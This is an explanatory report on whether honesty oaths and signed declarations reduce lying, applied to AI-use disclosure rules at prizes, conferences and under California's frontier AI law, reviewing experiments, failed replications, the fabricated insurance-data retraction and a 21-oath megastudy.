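# Do self-declared honesty commitments constrain behavior enough to support AI disclosure rules?

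## What is a self-declared honesty commitment, and which AI rules depend on one?

An honesty commitment is a statement in which a person or an organisation promises to be truthful or to follow a rule. Tax offices, universities and employers have long used them. *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions the Swedish income-tax return, on which taxpayers before 2002 promised "in honor" that their figures were correct, and the codes of conduct that the world's 500 largest corporations have new staff sign. In each case the person who holds the information vouches for it, usually because checking it from outside would cost too much. Rules about artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on such commitments in three main forms.

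The first is the no-AI declaration, a statement that the declarer has not used AI, or will not use it, in a piece of work. The Caine Prize for African Writing adopted one in November 2026, after a magazine reported that detection software had rated the year's winning story as machine-written. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) describes the review that followed the report, which drew on interviews with the author and metadata from drafts. The trustees decided that the award stands, according to the Caine Prize's *Press* page. Publishers who submit stories and all shortlisted writers must now make an AI declaration. According to *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (Entangled Text, 2026), a news item from a vendor of writing software, the new policy excludes AI-generated text even if a human has rewritten it, but still permits spelling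 and grammar tools.

In an AI-use disclosure, by contrast, the person states that they did use AI and, usually, what they used it for. The organisers of ICLR 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations, allowed authors to use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) but required them to disclose any use.

The third form is self-attestation, also called self-certification, in which an organisation states that it meets a standard and no outsider checks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The public relies largely on what a developer publishes to learn whether it is following its framework, and the Act forbids materially false statements about this.

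Researchers have tested several similar devices, and a finding about one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. An honesty oath, or pledge, is a commitment that a person makes before any chance to cheat arises. A veracity statement is a signed line on a form confirming that the information on it is true. A moral reminder brings moral standards to mind but involves no commitment. An honor code is an institution's standing rules on honesty, which members accept and usually help to enforce.

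### Broken promises, false statements and silence

People can get around an AI rule in three ways, which differ in how it feels to use them and how easy they are to prove.

One example comes from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers for a conference. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on reviewers' use of LLMs. Policy A banned it, apart from inadvertent use through things like web search and spell-checkers. Policy B let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their prose. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers assigned each of them one policy, which they had to follow. A reviewer who accepted Policy A and later pasted a paper into a chatbot broke a promise, but may have sincerely meant to keep it before the deadline approached. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues,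 2026) announced penalties for such reviewers and added that it was passing no judgment on anyone's intentions, which wasn't necessary to establish that they had broken their promise.

A false statement leaves less room for honest error, because a writer who signs a declaration when submitting a story that no AI system wrote any of it knows at that moment whether this is true. For the Caine Prize, the publisher signs for every entry and may not know how a writer worked, so it can sign a false statement in good faith. This is presumably one reason the shortlisted writers must sign too.

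People can also stay silent about their AI use. An ICLR author who used an LLM and leaves out the disclosure has written no false sentence. If asked, the author can claim to have forgotten, or to have thought the use too slight to count. Silence is probably the easiest of the three on the conscience, and an organiser will struggle to show that it was deliberate. The design of the form can change this. The Association of Commonwealth Universities (ACU) attaches a disclosure template to its AI policy, with an overall declaration, a section for the details of use and a final declaration. If every applicant has to complete a form like that, anyone who wants to hide AI use must sign a false statement instead of staying silent.

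### When deception pays

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people break rules when the gain exceeds the punishment they expect. Later work on honesty adds an inward cost. Put together, a person deceives when

b > c + pS

Here b is how much more a person gains by deceiving than by taking their best honest option. For a writer facing a no-AI rule, that option might be to write the story unaided or submit it elsewhere. The lying cost c is the psychological burden of making a false statement, apart from any punishment. The chance of detection is p, the penalty is S, and the expected sanction is pS.

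The rule itself helps determine b. The News International's *AI-written books can now win a literary prize* (2026) describes the Prix Pascal, a French prize for books written with AI, whose entrants must explain which model and prompts they used. Because the prize requires AI use, entrants gain little by hiding it. At the Caine Prize, admitting AI use would end the story's chance of winning.

A commitment can work on the other side of the inequality by raising c, so that the lie weighs more on the person who tells it, or by raising pS, so that a lie is easier to prove and punish. ICML's policy explicitly raised pS. It treated deviating from the assigned regime as a violation of the conference's academic integrity policy, and the organisers could reject the reviewer's own papers for it. A reviewer who had not agreed to the rules would have had a decent defence against that penalty.

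An invented example shows how the two routes compare. Suppose c is spread evenly from 0 to 40 across a population, so that a quarter of people have a lying cost below 10 and half have one below 20. With a gain of 12 and no enforcement, everyone with c below 12 deceives, or 30% of people (12/40). If an oath raises everybody's c by 4, only people who started below 8 still deceive, and the share drops to 20%. With a gain of 30, the same oath lowers the share from 75% to 65%, a much smaller proportional drop.

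| | Gain of 12 | Gain of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No oath, no enforcement | 30% | 75% |
| Oath that adds 4 to c | 20% | 65% |
| Expected sanction of 20, no oath | 0% | 25% |

The oath reduces deception by a third at low stakes but by about an eighth at high stakes, where the expected sanction reduces it by two thirds.

This result depends on several assumptions, most obviously the sizes assigned to the oath and the sanction. In this model, a unit of conscience has the same effect as a unit of expected sanction, so the sanction in the table works better because it is worth 20 and the oath is worth 4. If they were worth the same, they would work equally well. Experiments on oaths try to measure how much real oaths add, which could be something like 4, 20 or nothing.

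Another assumption is that the oath adds the same amount to everyone's c. Suppose instead that it raises each person's c by half, which seems at least as plausible, since someone with no scruples has none for an oath to strengthen. With a gain of 12, this oath also cuts deception from 30% to 20%. With a gain of 30, it cuts deception from 75% to 50%, far better than the 65% in the table. The two kinds of oath would look the same in an experiment with small stakes, but they imply very different rates of deception for a literary prize or a product launch.

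The even spread of c also matters. If half the population had a lying cost of 2 and the other half 35, half would deceive whether the gain was 12 or 30, and an oath worth 4 would change nobody's decision. A sanction of 20 would stop all deception at a gain of 12 but none at a gain of 30. An oath changes the decisions only of people whose lying cost is slightly below the gain, so it has little effect when there are few of them.

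Finally, the model treats p and S as interchangeable, so that a 10% chance of losing 200 deters as well as a 1% chance of losing 2,000. *The science of honesty*, a review by Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), describes evidence against this from a 2021 experiment by Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues. Participants could repeatedly earn more by answering dishonestly. After a period without enforcement, the experimenters began checking some answers and fining dishonest ones. Some participants faced rare large fines and others frequent small ones, with the same expected punishment. Both regimes made people more honest, but frequent small fines worked much better, especially on those who had cheated most. Most other experiments, however, found either no effect of the chance of detection or a stronger effect of severity. Shalvi and colleagues suspect that this is because those experiments gave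 people so few chances to lie. Academics who submit and review papers every year look more like Teodorescu's participants, so a large S may not make up for the low p under AI rules.

p can be very low. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs a prize for unpublished short fiction, has entrants confirm that the work is their own. It does not use AI checkers, because feeding unpublished stories to one would raise problems of consent and artistic ownership. The Caine Prize's new policy, as Entangled Text reports it, requires the writer's consent before a detector scan. These reasons are respectable, but they mean that compliance depends mostly on c.

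### How experimenters measure lying

Nobody can observe c directly, so researchers build situations in which people can gain by lying and count how many do. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pools 565 such experiments, covering 44,050 choices, and describes the common designs.

In the die-roll task, a participant rolls a die in private and is paid more for reporting a higher number, such as $1 for a one and $2 for a two. Honest reports from a large group should average 3.5, so an average of 4.2 shows that some people lied, but the experimenter can't tell who. Cagala and colleagues used a computerised version in which the software drew and recorded the number, so they could identify individual liars. About 32% of their participants cheated. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced the private version in 2013, only 39% of participants were fully honest. The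 two games paid out differently, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to lie less when someone could know.

The matrix task requires effort. Participants get a set of grids, each with 12 three-digit numbers, and look in each grid for the two that add up to exactly 10, such as 4.56 and 5.44. Time runs out before most people finish. Participants then count their own solutions and pay themselves accordingly. The experimenter either compares their claims with the scores of a control group whose answers are checked, or secretly matches each person's worksheet to their claim. Gerlach and colleagues point out that not every false report is dishonest, because people miscount or wrongly believe they have found a pair.

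In a tax game, participants earn some money, learn the tax rate and declare their income, and the experimenter taxes only what they declare. The experimenter audits declarations with a stated probability and fines participants whose declared income differs from their true income. The game usually runs for many rounds. It is the only one of the three tasks that has p and S built in, and it produces behavior that a simple model would not predict. In one such study, which Shalvi and colleagues cite, compliance fell after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb crater effect, and they usually explain it by saying that people underestimate the chance of another audit so soon.

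The die-roll and matrix tasks normally set pS at or near zero, and many people are still honest in them. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 die-roll studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that people on average gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. So c is real, and for many people it is large. Shalvi and colleagues mention an experiment in which a significant fraction of participants turned down €150 for a single lie. Other people take the maximum at the first opportunity. This mix looks more like the lumpy population described above than an even spread.

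Conferences and regulators can learn only so much from such tasks, because the stakes are mostly a few dollars, the loss falls on an experimenter's budget, and each person decides alone. Shalvi and colleagues criticize their own field on these grounds, saying that researchers know a lot about isolated people who can't be caught and much less about everyone else.

### What a signature might change

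Why would signing something raise c at all? One answer is that people keep promises, and there are two accounts of why they do.

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) attributes promise-keeping to guilt. In its game, player A can opt out, leaving both players with $5, or trust player B. If A trusts, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or choose an option called Roll, which pays B $10 and gives A a five-in-six chance of $12, worth $10 on average. On this account, B feels guilty in proportion to how much B thinks A expects. Let τ be the probability that B believes A assigns to Roll, and γ be B's sensitivity to guilt. Taking the $14 is then worth 14 − 10γτ to B, who will choose Roll when that falls below 10. If γ is 0.5, B cooperates only when τ is above 0.8. A promise from B raises A's expectations, and because B knows this, τ rises, which gives B a reason to keep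 the promise. In the experiment, promises went with much more cooperation. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results when the experiment was repeated under double-blind conditions, in which fear of an onlooker should play no part.

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) suspected that people simply dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. He let pairs of students chat before a similar game, and most promised each other to cooperate. To separate the two ideas, he then gave half of the deciding players a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the new partner didn't know. Some deciders therefore faced a person who had received a promise from someone else and expected cooperation just as much. Deciders who had made a promise cooperated 73% of the time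 with the person they had made it to. With a new partner who had received someone else's promise, they cooperated 54% of the time, about the same as when nobody had promised anything. Their beliefs about what the partner expected hardly differed. Since both groups had made a promise to somebody, the gap can't come from promisers being nicer people.

This is only partly encouraging for AI declarations. Vanberg's students wrote their own promises to a particular person minutes before they acted, whereas an author who ticks a box under standard wording makes a promise to nobody in particular and may have only skimmed the text. If Charness and Dufwenberg are right, authors will also feel little guilt about breaking a declaration that editors openly treat as a formality, because it raises no expectations.

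A second route is through self-image. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed self-concept maintenance theory, which holds that people want money but also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat a little, up to the point where they would have to revise their opinion of themselves. This would explain why participants in matrix tasks tend to inflate their scores by a few grids and rarely claim to have solved them all. A rival explanation is that people avoid extreme claims because such claims look suspicious to others. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

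On this theory, c depends on the excuses available. In a 2011 experiment that Shalvi and colleagues describe, participants rolled a die under a cup and had to report the first roll. Those allowed only one roll lied very little, while those allowed three lied more, apparently because a six on the second roll made reporting "six" feel less like an invention. Pooled data from many studies show the same pattern, though online versions have given mixed results. AI rules create such excuses whenever the line between permitted and forbidden use is unclear. A writer who had a chatbot recast whole paragraphs can count this as grammar checking and sign the declaration with a fairly clear conscience. A declaration that names the forbidden act would remove that excuse.

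The third and simplest route is attention. A person in a hurry may not think about the rule, and being asked to sign a commitment reminds them of it. A moral reminder should work just as well for this without a signature, so if signing works only by drawing attention to the rule, the commitment itself is unnecessary.

All three routes depend on one person's conscience, which makes the developer's self-attestation an odd case. A company has no c of its own, and the employees who draft, approve and sign the statement can each regard it as mostly somebody else's. Shalvi and colleagues report that when a lie required two or more people to act together, about a fifth of some 2,700 participants lied as much as possible, and working with others seems to provide a justification for lying. For companies, then, honesty probably depends mainly on pS.

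A request to sign can also backfire. A stern declaration might provoke reactance, which is psychologists' term for the urge to do something because someone has restricted it. The request might also make cheating seem common. If an exam board suddenly has everybody sign a no-cheating form, students have grounds to suspect that many of them cheat, and breaking a rule does less damage to self-respect when others break it too. Cagala and colleagues tested for reactance by comparing two wordings. One group acknowledged "the principles of ethically sound behavior", which restricts nothing. The other declared that they would not violate the rules, under a warning that violators could lose access to future experiments. Neither wording changed how many people cheated. Since some people could have become more honest while others rebelled, leaving the average unchanged, the experimenters also measured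 how prone each participant was to reactance, two weeks after the laboratory sessions. This made no systematic difference to the effect of signing.

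## What did the failed replications test, and what did they leave open?

Two well-known findings suggested that a small prompt could make people much more honest. Students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments seemed to stop cheating, and people who signed a form at the top seemed to fill it in more truthfully than people who signed at the bottom. Neither finding held up when researchers repeated the experiments with far more participants. But very little of this research compared people who had made a commitment with people who hadn't, so the failed replications are weak evidence that honesty pledges don't work.

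### Recalling the Ten Commandments

Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported the Ten Commandments experiment in the 2008 paper where they set out self-concept maintenance theory. The theory implies that people will cheat less if they are reminded of morality just before they have the chance.

According to *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018), the 229 participants wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. All of them then worked on 20 matrices. Half tore the matrix sheet out of their booklet and reported their own score, so they could inflate it undetected. The other half handed in their sheets. Two people, drawn at random, would receive $10 for each matrix.

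Participants whose sheets the experimenters could check solved about 3.1 matrices, whichever list they had written. Those who could cheat claimed 4.22 after recalling books but only 2.77 after recalling the Commandments, so the reminder seemed to eliminate cheating. The difference of 1.45 matrices is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48). Each of these two groups had only about 50 people, so the estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 2.61 matrices.

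The study became one of the most cited in research on deception and informed a set of policy recommendations to President Obama. Verschuere and colleagues organised the first published direct replication, a repeat using the same method, in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. Mazar, Amir and Ariely supplied their materials and approved the protocol, and the laboratories publicly committed to it before they began. The main analysis covered 4,674 students at the 19 laboratories that met the entry criteria or had obtained an exception before anyone looked at the data.

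Among students who could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more matrices than those who had recalled books. The 95% interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out a reduction close to 1.45 for these students. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce, and the reminder didn't work better where students were more religious. Adding the other six laboratories raised the estimate slightly, to 0.17 more matrices.

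The students in the replication hardly cheated, which left little cheating for a reminder to prevent. In 2008, people who had recalled books claimed 1.16 more matrices when they could cheat than when they couldn't. In the replication, that gap was 0.15, and its interval included zero. The incentive may have been too weak, since claiming an extra matrix was worth ten cents on average if a laboratory drew two winners from 200 students, though the incentive was about equally weak in 2008. Students in the replication who had recalled the Commandments still claimed 0.24 more matrices when they could cheat than when they couldn't, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44, so the reminder doesn't seem to have stopped what cheating there was.

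The replication is strong evidence against relying on the 2008 result, but weaker evidence about how a reminder would affect people who are cheating a lot. Verschuere and colleagues recommended that future studies use tasks in which cheating is unambiguous. In 2024 the *Journal of Marketing Research* attached an expression of concern about replicability to the 2008 paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*.

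None of these students promised anything. They got a moral reminder that was only loosely related to cheating on matrix puzzles. If people keep promises because they dislike breaking their word, as Vanberg argued, recalling the Commandments wouldn't engage that motive. The result bears mainly on the attention route, and counts against the version in which thinking about morality in general is enough. It doesn't show what would happen if a conference reminded reviewers, on the page where they submit their reviews, that they had agreed not to use a chatbot. Besides being a moral nudge, that reminder would inform any reviewers who might have forgotten the rule or never read it properly.

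### Moving the signature line

People sign most forms after filling them in, when they have already had the chance to lie. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman proposed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) moving the signature to the top, so that people would think about ethics before that chance came. Two laboratory studies and one field study in the paper seemed to support the idea.

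In the larger laboratory study, 101 participants earned $1 for each number puzzle they said they had solved. They threw away their worksheets before reporting, unaware that an identifier on each sheet let the experimenters look up their real score. They then declared their earnings and travel costs on a mock tax form. A third signed a veracity statement at the top, a third signed it at the bottom, and a third saw no statement. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. Travel claims averaged $9.62 among those who signed at the bottom and $5.27 among those who signed at the top. The second study repeated the comparison of top and bottom with 60 participants.

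In the far larger field study, a car insurer apparently sent out 13,488 forms asking customers for their odometer readings, with a promise of truthfulness to sign at either the top or the bottom. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles (10%) since their previous reading than those who signed at the bottom. Higher mileage tends to mean a higher premium, so the researchers took this as a sign of honesty.

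Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and Bazerman set out to build on these findings while studying how to keep people honest online, and they expected signing first to help. When it repeatedly failed to, they asked the rest of the 2012 team to join them in a direct replication of the larger laboratory study. All seven researchers co-wrote the resulting paper. The table uses the figures that *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) gives for both papers. A negative number means that people who signed at the top cheated less.

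| Study | Participants | What people reported | Effect of signing at the top (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, laboratory study 1 | 101 | Puzzles solved | −1.05 |
| 2012, laboratory study 2 | 60 | Puzzles solved | −0.53 |
| 2012, field study | 13,488 | Odometer readings | −0.20 |
| 2020, study 1 | 444 | Die rolls | 0.11 |
| 2020, study 2 | 408 | Anagrams solved | −0.01 |
| 2020, study 3 | 442 | Anagrams solved | 0.05 |
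| 2020, study 4 | 743 | Anagrams solved | −0.05 |
| 2020, study 5 | 2,522 | Anagrams solved | 0.01 |
| 2020, study 6 (direct replication) | 1,235 | Puzzles solved | −0.04 |

The six new studies had 5,794 participants in total. All six confidence intervals include zero, and none includes a reduction in cheating larger than about 0.2. The direct replication found no effect on the share of people who cheated, how much they cheated or the travel expenses they claimed.

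This is a more convincing null result than the one for the Ten Commandments because there was plenty of cheating to reduce. In the direct replication, 56% of the people who signed at the bottom cheated. Kristal and colleagues also varied many of the conditions that might have hidden an effect, including whether participants wrote by hand or typed, whether they worked in a laboratory or online, and whether the form looked like an ordinary answer sheet or an official tax return. No effect appeared under any of these conditions. The stakes never exceeded about $50, though, so the result is weaker evidence about people with a career or a large prize to lose.

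### The fabricated insurance data

While preparing the 2020 paper, Kristal and colleagues found a large difference between the two groups in the old field data. Before the experiment began, customers who signed at the bottom had an average odometer reading of 75,034 miles, while those who signed at the top had an average of 59,693. If the insurer had assigned customers at random, the averages for groups of this size would rarely have differed by more than about 1,700 miles. The actual gap was over 15,000 miles, six times the effect that the 2012 paper reported. Kristal and colleagues suggested that the randomisation might have failed, and they posted the data online.

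Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a much bigger problem. They worked with Data Colada, a blog on which Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons scrutinise published research, and in August 2021 the blog set out the evidence:

- The distances driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, and stopped there. As many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500. Real drivers cluster around a typical distance.
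- People who write down an odometer reading often round it to the nearest hundred or thousand. Many had done so in the earlier readings, but the readings from the experiment showed no sign of rounding.
- Half the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different font from the rest. These looked like copies of the other half, with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added to each.

Data Colada concluded that someone had produced all the readings from the experiment with a random number generator. If so, the field study contains no information about signing. PNAS retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, according to *Paper #100* on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors state who collected the data for their joint papers.

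No official finding has established who fabricated the insurance data, and Data Colada couldn't tell from the file. The insurer, The Hartford, said in 2023 that it had provided data on only about 3,700 policies and that the manipulation happened after it sent them to Ariely, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data* (2023). Ariely, the only author in contact with the company, denies falsifying anything and says his involvement ended when he obtained the file. Duke University, where he works, investigated. In *About the investigation of my work*, a statement Duke approved for posting, Ariely (2024) reports that the committee found no evidence that he had falsified data or knowingly used falsified data, but determined that he should have done more to keep faulty data out of the paper. Duke itself has declined to confirm or detail the findings, according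 to Ethier's *Data Colada Accuses Duke’s Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data* (2026).

In September 2026, another journal retracted a 2002 paper by Ariely on deadlines and procrastination, after Data Colada reported signs of tampering in its data too. According to Retraction Watch, he accepted that the data "cannot be trusted" and said he wasn't sure how it had happened.

*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), a post on the Data Colada blog, reports a separate problem with the larger laboratory study from 2012. Eight entries in the study's spreadsheet were duplicated or out of order, and these entries showed an enormous effect in the predicted direction. Excel's hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas indicated that someone had moved several of them by hand from one experimental condition to another. Data Colada identified Gino as the only author involved in collecting and analysing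 the data for this study.

Harvard Business School investigated this paper and three others by Gino and found that her research on lying and cheating rested on falsified data. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Gino denies the allegations and sued. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims without a trial (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). The claims were about Harvard's treatment of her, including breach of contract and sex discrimination. Later that month she asked the judge to reconsider the contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

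The 2020 paper's null results are probably more reliable than the 2012 findings, even though Gino and Ariely were authors of both papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Paper #24*, every author except Gino approved a statement that Kristal collected the data for all six studies and holds the complete raw files. The fabricated 2012 data no longer count as evidence that signing first works, but Kristal's studies would be evidence against it even if those data had been genuine.

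### Signing first, signing last and not signing

Everyone in the direct replication signed a veracity statement, and only its position on the form varied. The results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the statement were removed.

The invented population from earlier, with lying costs spread evenly from 0 to 40, shows why. Suppose people gain 12 by lying and face no enforcement. If a signature adds 4 to the lying cost whether people sign at the top or the bottom, 20% lie in each group. If it adds nothing, 30% lie in each group. An experiment that compares top with bottom finds no difference in either case, even though the signature prevents a third of lies in the first.

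A signature at the bottom could plausibly affect honesty, because anyone who has filled in a tax return before knows it is coming, and someone who feels uneasy on reaching it can go back and change the figures. The signature at the top may also have been a weak commitment. In the tax-form studies, the declaration began "I declare that I carefully examined this return", but people signed it before filling in the form, and it didn't promise that they would do so truthfully.

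The 2020 paper contains only a little evidence on whether signing an honesty statement works better than not signing one. Its die-roll study included a group that signed nothing, and this group reported about the same numbers as the others. But all the groups cheated only slightly, reporting averages between 14 and 15 when honest reports would have averaged 13, so the study had little chance of detecting an improvement. The paper also mentions an unpublished laboratory experiment by the 2012 team in which people who signed first were more honest than people who saw no statement. It presents all this evidence as too thin to support a conclusion, and expressly makes no claim about honor codes, oaths or honesty statements in general.

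In a note added to the Many Co-Authors entry in 2024, Mazar pointed out the same split in the wider literature. Studies that move a signature, or add one at the top of a form that already has one at the bottom, have generally found no effect. Several experiments that compared an oath taken beforehand with no oath have found more honesty with the oath, although one found more cheating. Mazar didn't claim to know why, but listed differences in wording, tasks and the amount of cheating as possible reasons.

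These laboratory tasks also didn't test a signature's legal effect. Participants who overstated a puzzle score faced no penalty, so signing could affect only their reluctance to lie. On a real form, signing can also raise the expected penalty, as agreeing to the rules did for ICML's reviewers, and it would do so about equally well at the top or bottom of the page. These results give a publisher no reason to expect more truthful answers from moving a no-AI declaration from the last page of a submission form to the first, but dropping the declaration might remove a deterrent that these studies didn't measure.

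### What governments did with the finding

Putting the signature first looked like an ideal policy because it seemed to cost nothing, restricted nobody and had the support of a field trial with thousands of customers. Governments around the world put effort into applying it, according to Kristal and colleagues, and The Times of Israel's *Claims swirl around academic Ariely after honesty study found to be dishonest* reports that insurance companies adopted it too. But one local government that worked with Whillans spent six months and $15,000 in staff time trying to make the change.

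In 2012, the same year as the PNAS paper, the British government's Behavioural Insights Team published the results of a local authority's test, which found no significant difference between signing a form at the top and signing it at the bottom. The 2020 paper recommended that practitioners stop using signatures at the top to encourage honesty.

The two laboratory studies were too small to be convincing by themselves, even if their data had been sound. With 30 people in each group, a difference must reach about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If signing first had a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study of that size would detect it only about one time in eight, and whenever it did, it would overstate the effect at least two and a half times. Researchers need nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

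Sample size isn't the only problem, however, because the insurance study seemed to have thousands of people per group. A cautious official in 2012 could reasonably have thought that it settled the matter. The 2012 paper reported only the miles driven between the two odometer readings, so the official could not see that the groups' average starting readings differed by 15,000 miles. Anybody with the raw data could have found this in minutes, but the data didn't become public until 2020. A government that had asked for the data or run its own trial before redesigning its forms would have had a good chance of avoiding the mistake.

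## How much do honesty oaths reduce cheating in controlled experiments?

People who take an honesty oath cheat less on average, but usually only a little. The effect varies widely between experiments, from none to a drop of about four fifths in the rate of lying.

The broadest evidence comes from *Committed (dis)honesty* (2024), a meta-analysis that combines 445 effects from 121 articles, with 91,683 participants in 33 countries. In some experiments, people took an oath or pledge to be honest. In others, researchers made them feel committed to another person or a group. Oaths and pledges raised honesty by 0.27 standard deviations (g = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.36). If honesty followed a bell curve, the average person under oath would be more honest than about 61% of people who hadn't taken one.

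The true figure is probably lower, because journals are more likely to publish experiments in which an oath worked, so some failures are missing from the pooled results. Statisticians can look for signs of this bias and estimate the average without it. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*, report that the meta-analysis contained 124 effects of oaths, pledges and honor codes, and that the lowest corrected estimate was 0.14. At that estimate, the average person under oath would be more honest than about 56% of people not under oath.

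The 124 effects also varied far more than chance would produce. The experiments differed in wording, timing, task and method of signing all at once, so we can't tell from the pooled results which of these made an oath work.

Commitment to other people had the opposite effect, lowering honesty by 0.17 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.24). Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues discuss several possible reasons in *Committed Dishonesty*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis. People who work together can share justifications and blame, and those who work with several others may be more likely to meet one who already cheats.

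### A test of 21 oaths

Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested 21 oaths at once, in the same game and on the same population, to isolate the effect of wording. Researchers call this design a megastudy. The journal version is *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025). The team's 44 researchers proposed 98 interventions, voted to select 20 oaths, and added a plain baseline oath: "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study." They recruited 21,506 people in the UK and US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 1,000 people received each oath, and 953 received none.

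Participants sorted numbers into odd and even over four rounds, earning a penny for every second left on a 30-second clock. They then reported their income and paid a 35% tax on the amount they reported. The tax went to the Red Cross. Someone who had earned £1 kept 65p if they reported all of it and the full £1 if they reported nothing. The experimenters knew what everybody had earned but didn't punish anyone for lying.

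Compliance, meaning reported income as a share of actual income, averaged 82.3% without an oath and 86.2% with one (d = 0.09). The share of people who misreported fell from 31.3% to about 25%. The table gives the results for some of the oaths. The last column adjusts for the number of comparisons, because with 21 of them, one or two oaths would probably look effective by luck.

| What the oath said | Average compliance | People who misreported | Clearly better than no oath? |
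|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% | – |
| Plain baseline | 85.0% | 27.5% | No |
| Honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% | Yes |
| Misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% | Yes |
| Dishonest reporting takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 88.2% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Most people agree that honest reporting is right | 87.0% | 24.3% | Yes |
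| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% | No |
| Swearing "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | No |
| To earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% | No |

Ten oaths passed this test, and the researchers estimated their effects at 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, using a statistical model designed for data in which most people report either everything or nothing. In the raw averages, the effects of these oaths were 3.9 to 7.4 points. Luck probably also explains part of the best oath's lead over the other 20. When the researchers adjusted for this, its modelled effect fell from 8.5 points to 7.4.

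According to the paper, the best oath cut the tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. Both figures seem to be percentages of the tax paid. As percentages of the tax owed, the losses were about 18% and 10%, which fits the compliance figures and is still a reduction of about two fifths.

Yet 18.5% of the people who received the best oath still misreported their income. Some may have made honest mistakes, because participants had to report their earnings from memory. Another 720 people reported more than they had earned, which could only cost them money. The researchers left these people out of the analysis, but could not identify and exclude those who accidentally reported too little.

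### Does the wording matter?

The oaths that worked best named the exact behavior, prohibited misreporting or explained what was wrong with it. Appeals to honor, character and trust did little. This fits the idea that people cheat more when they have an excuse. Someone who slightly underreports their income can more easily tell themselves it hardly counts if they promised to be honest "in this study" than if they just promised to report their income honestly.

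The evidence for this ranking is weaker than the table suggests, because none of the 20 other oaths clearly beat the plain baseline oath. The two best were ahead of it by 5.2 and 4.4 points in the model, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about 1,000 people per oath, the study could detect a good oath's advantage over no oath much more easily than its smaller advantage over another oath.

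Grouping similar oaths gives a more reliable comparison. The three that defined or prohibited dishonesty averaged 88.0% compliance, while the three that appealed to social bonds averaged 84.1%. With about 3,000 people in each group, a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

It's also unclear whether the promise itself reduced cheating. An oath stating that misreporting is forbidden includes both a rule and a commitment, and the no-oath group got no statement of the rule. Zickfeld and colleagues point out that they didn't test the same text without the commitment, so a plain statement of the rule might have worked just as well.

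Forecasters were poor at predicting which oaths would work best. The researchers asked five groups to predict the results: their own collaborators, outside behavioral scientists, finance workers, members of the public and three AI chatbots. No group picked the most effective oath. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.07 for the collaborators and no higher than 0.18 for any other group. The scientists were better at judging how large the effects would be, with collaborators missing by 3.5 points on average and members of the public by 8.8. An organisation choosing between two declarations would therefore do better to test them than to ask an expert.

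### Timing, effort and persistence

The megastudy also varied when and how people took the oath. Those who took it just before reporting their income averaged 87.4% compliance, against 85.0% for those who took it before the sorting task. The researchers had set the smallest effect of interest at about five points, so they judged this difference too small to matter. The average effect of taking an oath at all also fell below that threshold.

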